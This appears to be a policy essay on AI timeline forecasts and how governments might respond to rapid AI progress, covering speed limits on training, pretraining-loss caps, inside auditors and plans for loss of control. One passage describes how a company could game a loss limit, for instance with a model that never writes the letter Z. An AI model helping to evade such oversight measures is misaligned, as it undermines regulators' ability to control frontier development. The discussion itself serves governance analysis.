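| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. The largest single reason for the November change was METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that level by November. The revision therefore depends heavily on one estimate, and Anthropic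 redacted most of the evidence for it.

Other forecasters made the opposite mistake in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Because forecasts have erred in both directions, a government would be unwise to base its plans on any one date.

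### Policy for gradual and uneven progress

If capabilities arrive one at a time, governments can regulate them by field. A medical regulator can test diagnostic systems while a transport regulator licenses self-driving cars, and each can tighten or relax its rules after seeing what goes wrong. Suppose a government takes two years to put a new rule into effect after an accident. That is fast enough if dangerous capabilities arrive five years apart, but if they arrive two months apart, 12 more will have appeared by the time the first rule takes effect.

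Governments can also pay for protective tools before they need them. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes, access to compute, and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. These measures could support research on keeping AI under control as well as treatments for neglected diseases.

Regulating AI separately in each field has a weakness when many products use the same general model. A hospital regulator and a banking regulator might each approve a product without noticing that the two products share a flaw. Some authority would still need to examine the underlying model.

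### Policy for rapid and broad progress

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If AI progress becomes much faster than lawmaking, governments will have to rely on powers and plans they already have. They will also need to pay more attention to AI research, because the acceleration would begin there.

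Chan and colleagues recommend three priorities:

- Governments should find out how far companies have automated AI research. Companies would report how much of the work AI does, how fast it is progressing and how they divide their spending between people and compute. Auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Companies use new models internally first, so rules that apply only at public release could miss the start of an explosion.
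- They should develop ways to steer and limit an explosion. Their options include requiring safety measures before research continues, limiting how much capabilities can rise in a given period, and preparing to shut down particular jobs in data centres. Some research might have to take place on computers with no connection to the internet. Countries could share information about incidents and make clear in advance how they would respond to a rival's explosion, including whether they would try to sabotage it.
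- They should prepare society for the effects. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI. They would also give courts, legislatures and citizens' groups AI tools for detecting and challenging abuses of power.

### Proposals to limit the pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider effort to control the pace of frontier AI. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether because he thinks a pause would be infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

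The proposed speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even if training took no time, a company could go through only about four to six generations a year. That would prevent the most extreme explosions, which happen only if generation times shrink towards zero. Progress could still be very fast if each generation were a large improvement. Regulators would also have to decide what counted as "much stronger".

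Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Delaying one stage of development achieves little if the company's other research continues.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new transformative capabilities when OpenAI's measure of pretraining loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that companies agree on a limit for this loss and not go below it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

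At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI's models would get from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate. A limit on loss would also cover improvements in efficiency that a limit on compute would miss. Tenobrus of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers this a large advantage, because much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using compute more efficiently.

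Kaplan, like Pachocki, wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, such as o3's. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic worries that companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they might spend the waiting period finding better ways to train models.

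Model losses are also hard to compare across companies. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 2.4. If one company divides the word into two fragments and the other into four, the average losses per fragment are 1.2 and 0.6. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more fragments per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. An independent body could largely solve this by testing every model on the same text and calculating the loss per character.

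Cheating would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z, so its measured loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Inspectors would spot such a crude trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

A limit could also create an overhang. If a company found improvements at its usual pace during a one-year limit, it could apply a year's worth of them as soon as the limit ended, or a rival could steal them. Larsen and colleagues still favour Pachocki's proposal, because even a temporary delay gives time to prepare and companies could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms too. That would deal with the overhang more directly, but inspectors would find researchers' ideas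 much harder to monitor than a few large training runs.

### The case against limits

Limits could concentrate power in the companies or officials who set them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Using independent regulators would address part of this objection, but they could abuse their powers too. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

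Delay also does harm. If AI eventually prevented a million deaths a year, postponing all its benefits by six months would lead to about 500,000 more deaths. The number could be smaller, though not zero, if hospitals and clinical trials were already the bottleneck. Supporters of a limit need to show that it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to justify that harm.

Enforcement may also be weak. A sceptic quoted by Scientific American said that, even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk later responded favourably to Amodei's first call for a slower pace, according to Karpf, but endorsing a proposal is much easier than following it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic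 CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to resist any legislation.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that restricting AI to a few organisations would deprive defenders of useful tools and make everyone depend on those organisations. Their argument is strong where many attackers have similar tools, as in ordinary cybercrime. It is weaker if one company or state gains a large secret lead, because measures such as better-protected hospitals would not stop it from using that lead.

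### Measures for either kind of progress

Several measures would be worth their cost whether progress turned out to be gradual or rapid:

- Companies could report how much AI research they have automated. If progress stayed gradual, the reports would help governments avoid unnecessary restrictions. If it accelerated, they might be the only early warning.
- Governments could pay for faster software repairs, post-quantum cryptography and cleaner indoor air. These protect against human hackers and natural diseases too.
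- Countries could test ways of verifying agreements about AI without committing themselves to any agreement. The work takes years, and inspectors can't improvise it in a crisis.
- Ministries could rehearse their response to a large cyberattack or sudden job losses, which could happen without an intelligence explosion.

A compulsory speed limit is harder to justify in both cases, because it would delay useful products even if no explosion was coming. A legislature could reduce this drawback by passing a limit now that took effect only when AI completed a certain share of companies' research with little supervision. The threshold would have to be low. At Anthropic that share rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, so a 50 per cent threshold might leave regulators only a few months between noticing the trend and having to act.
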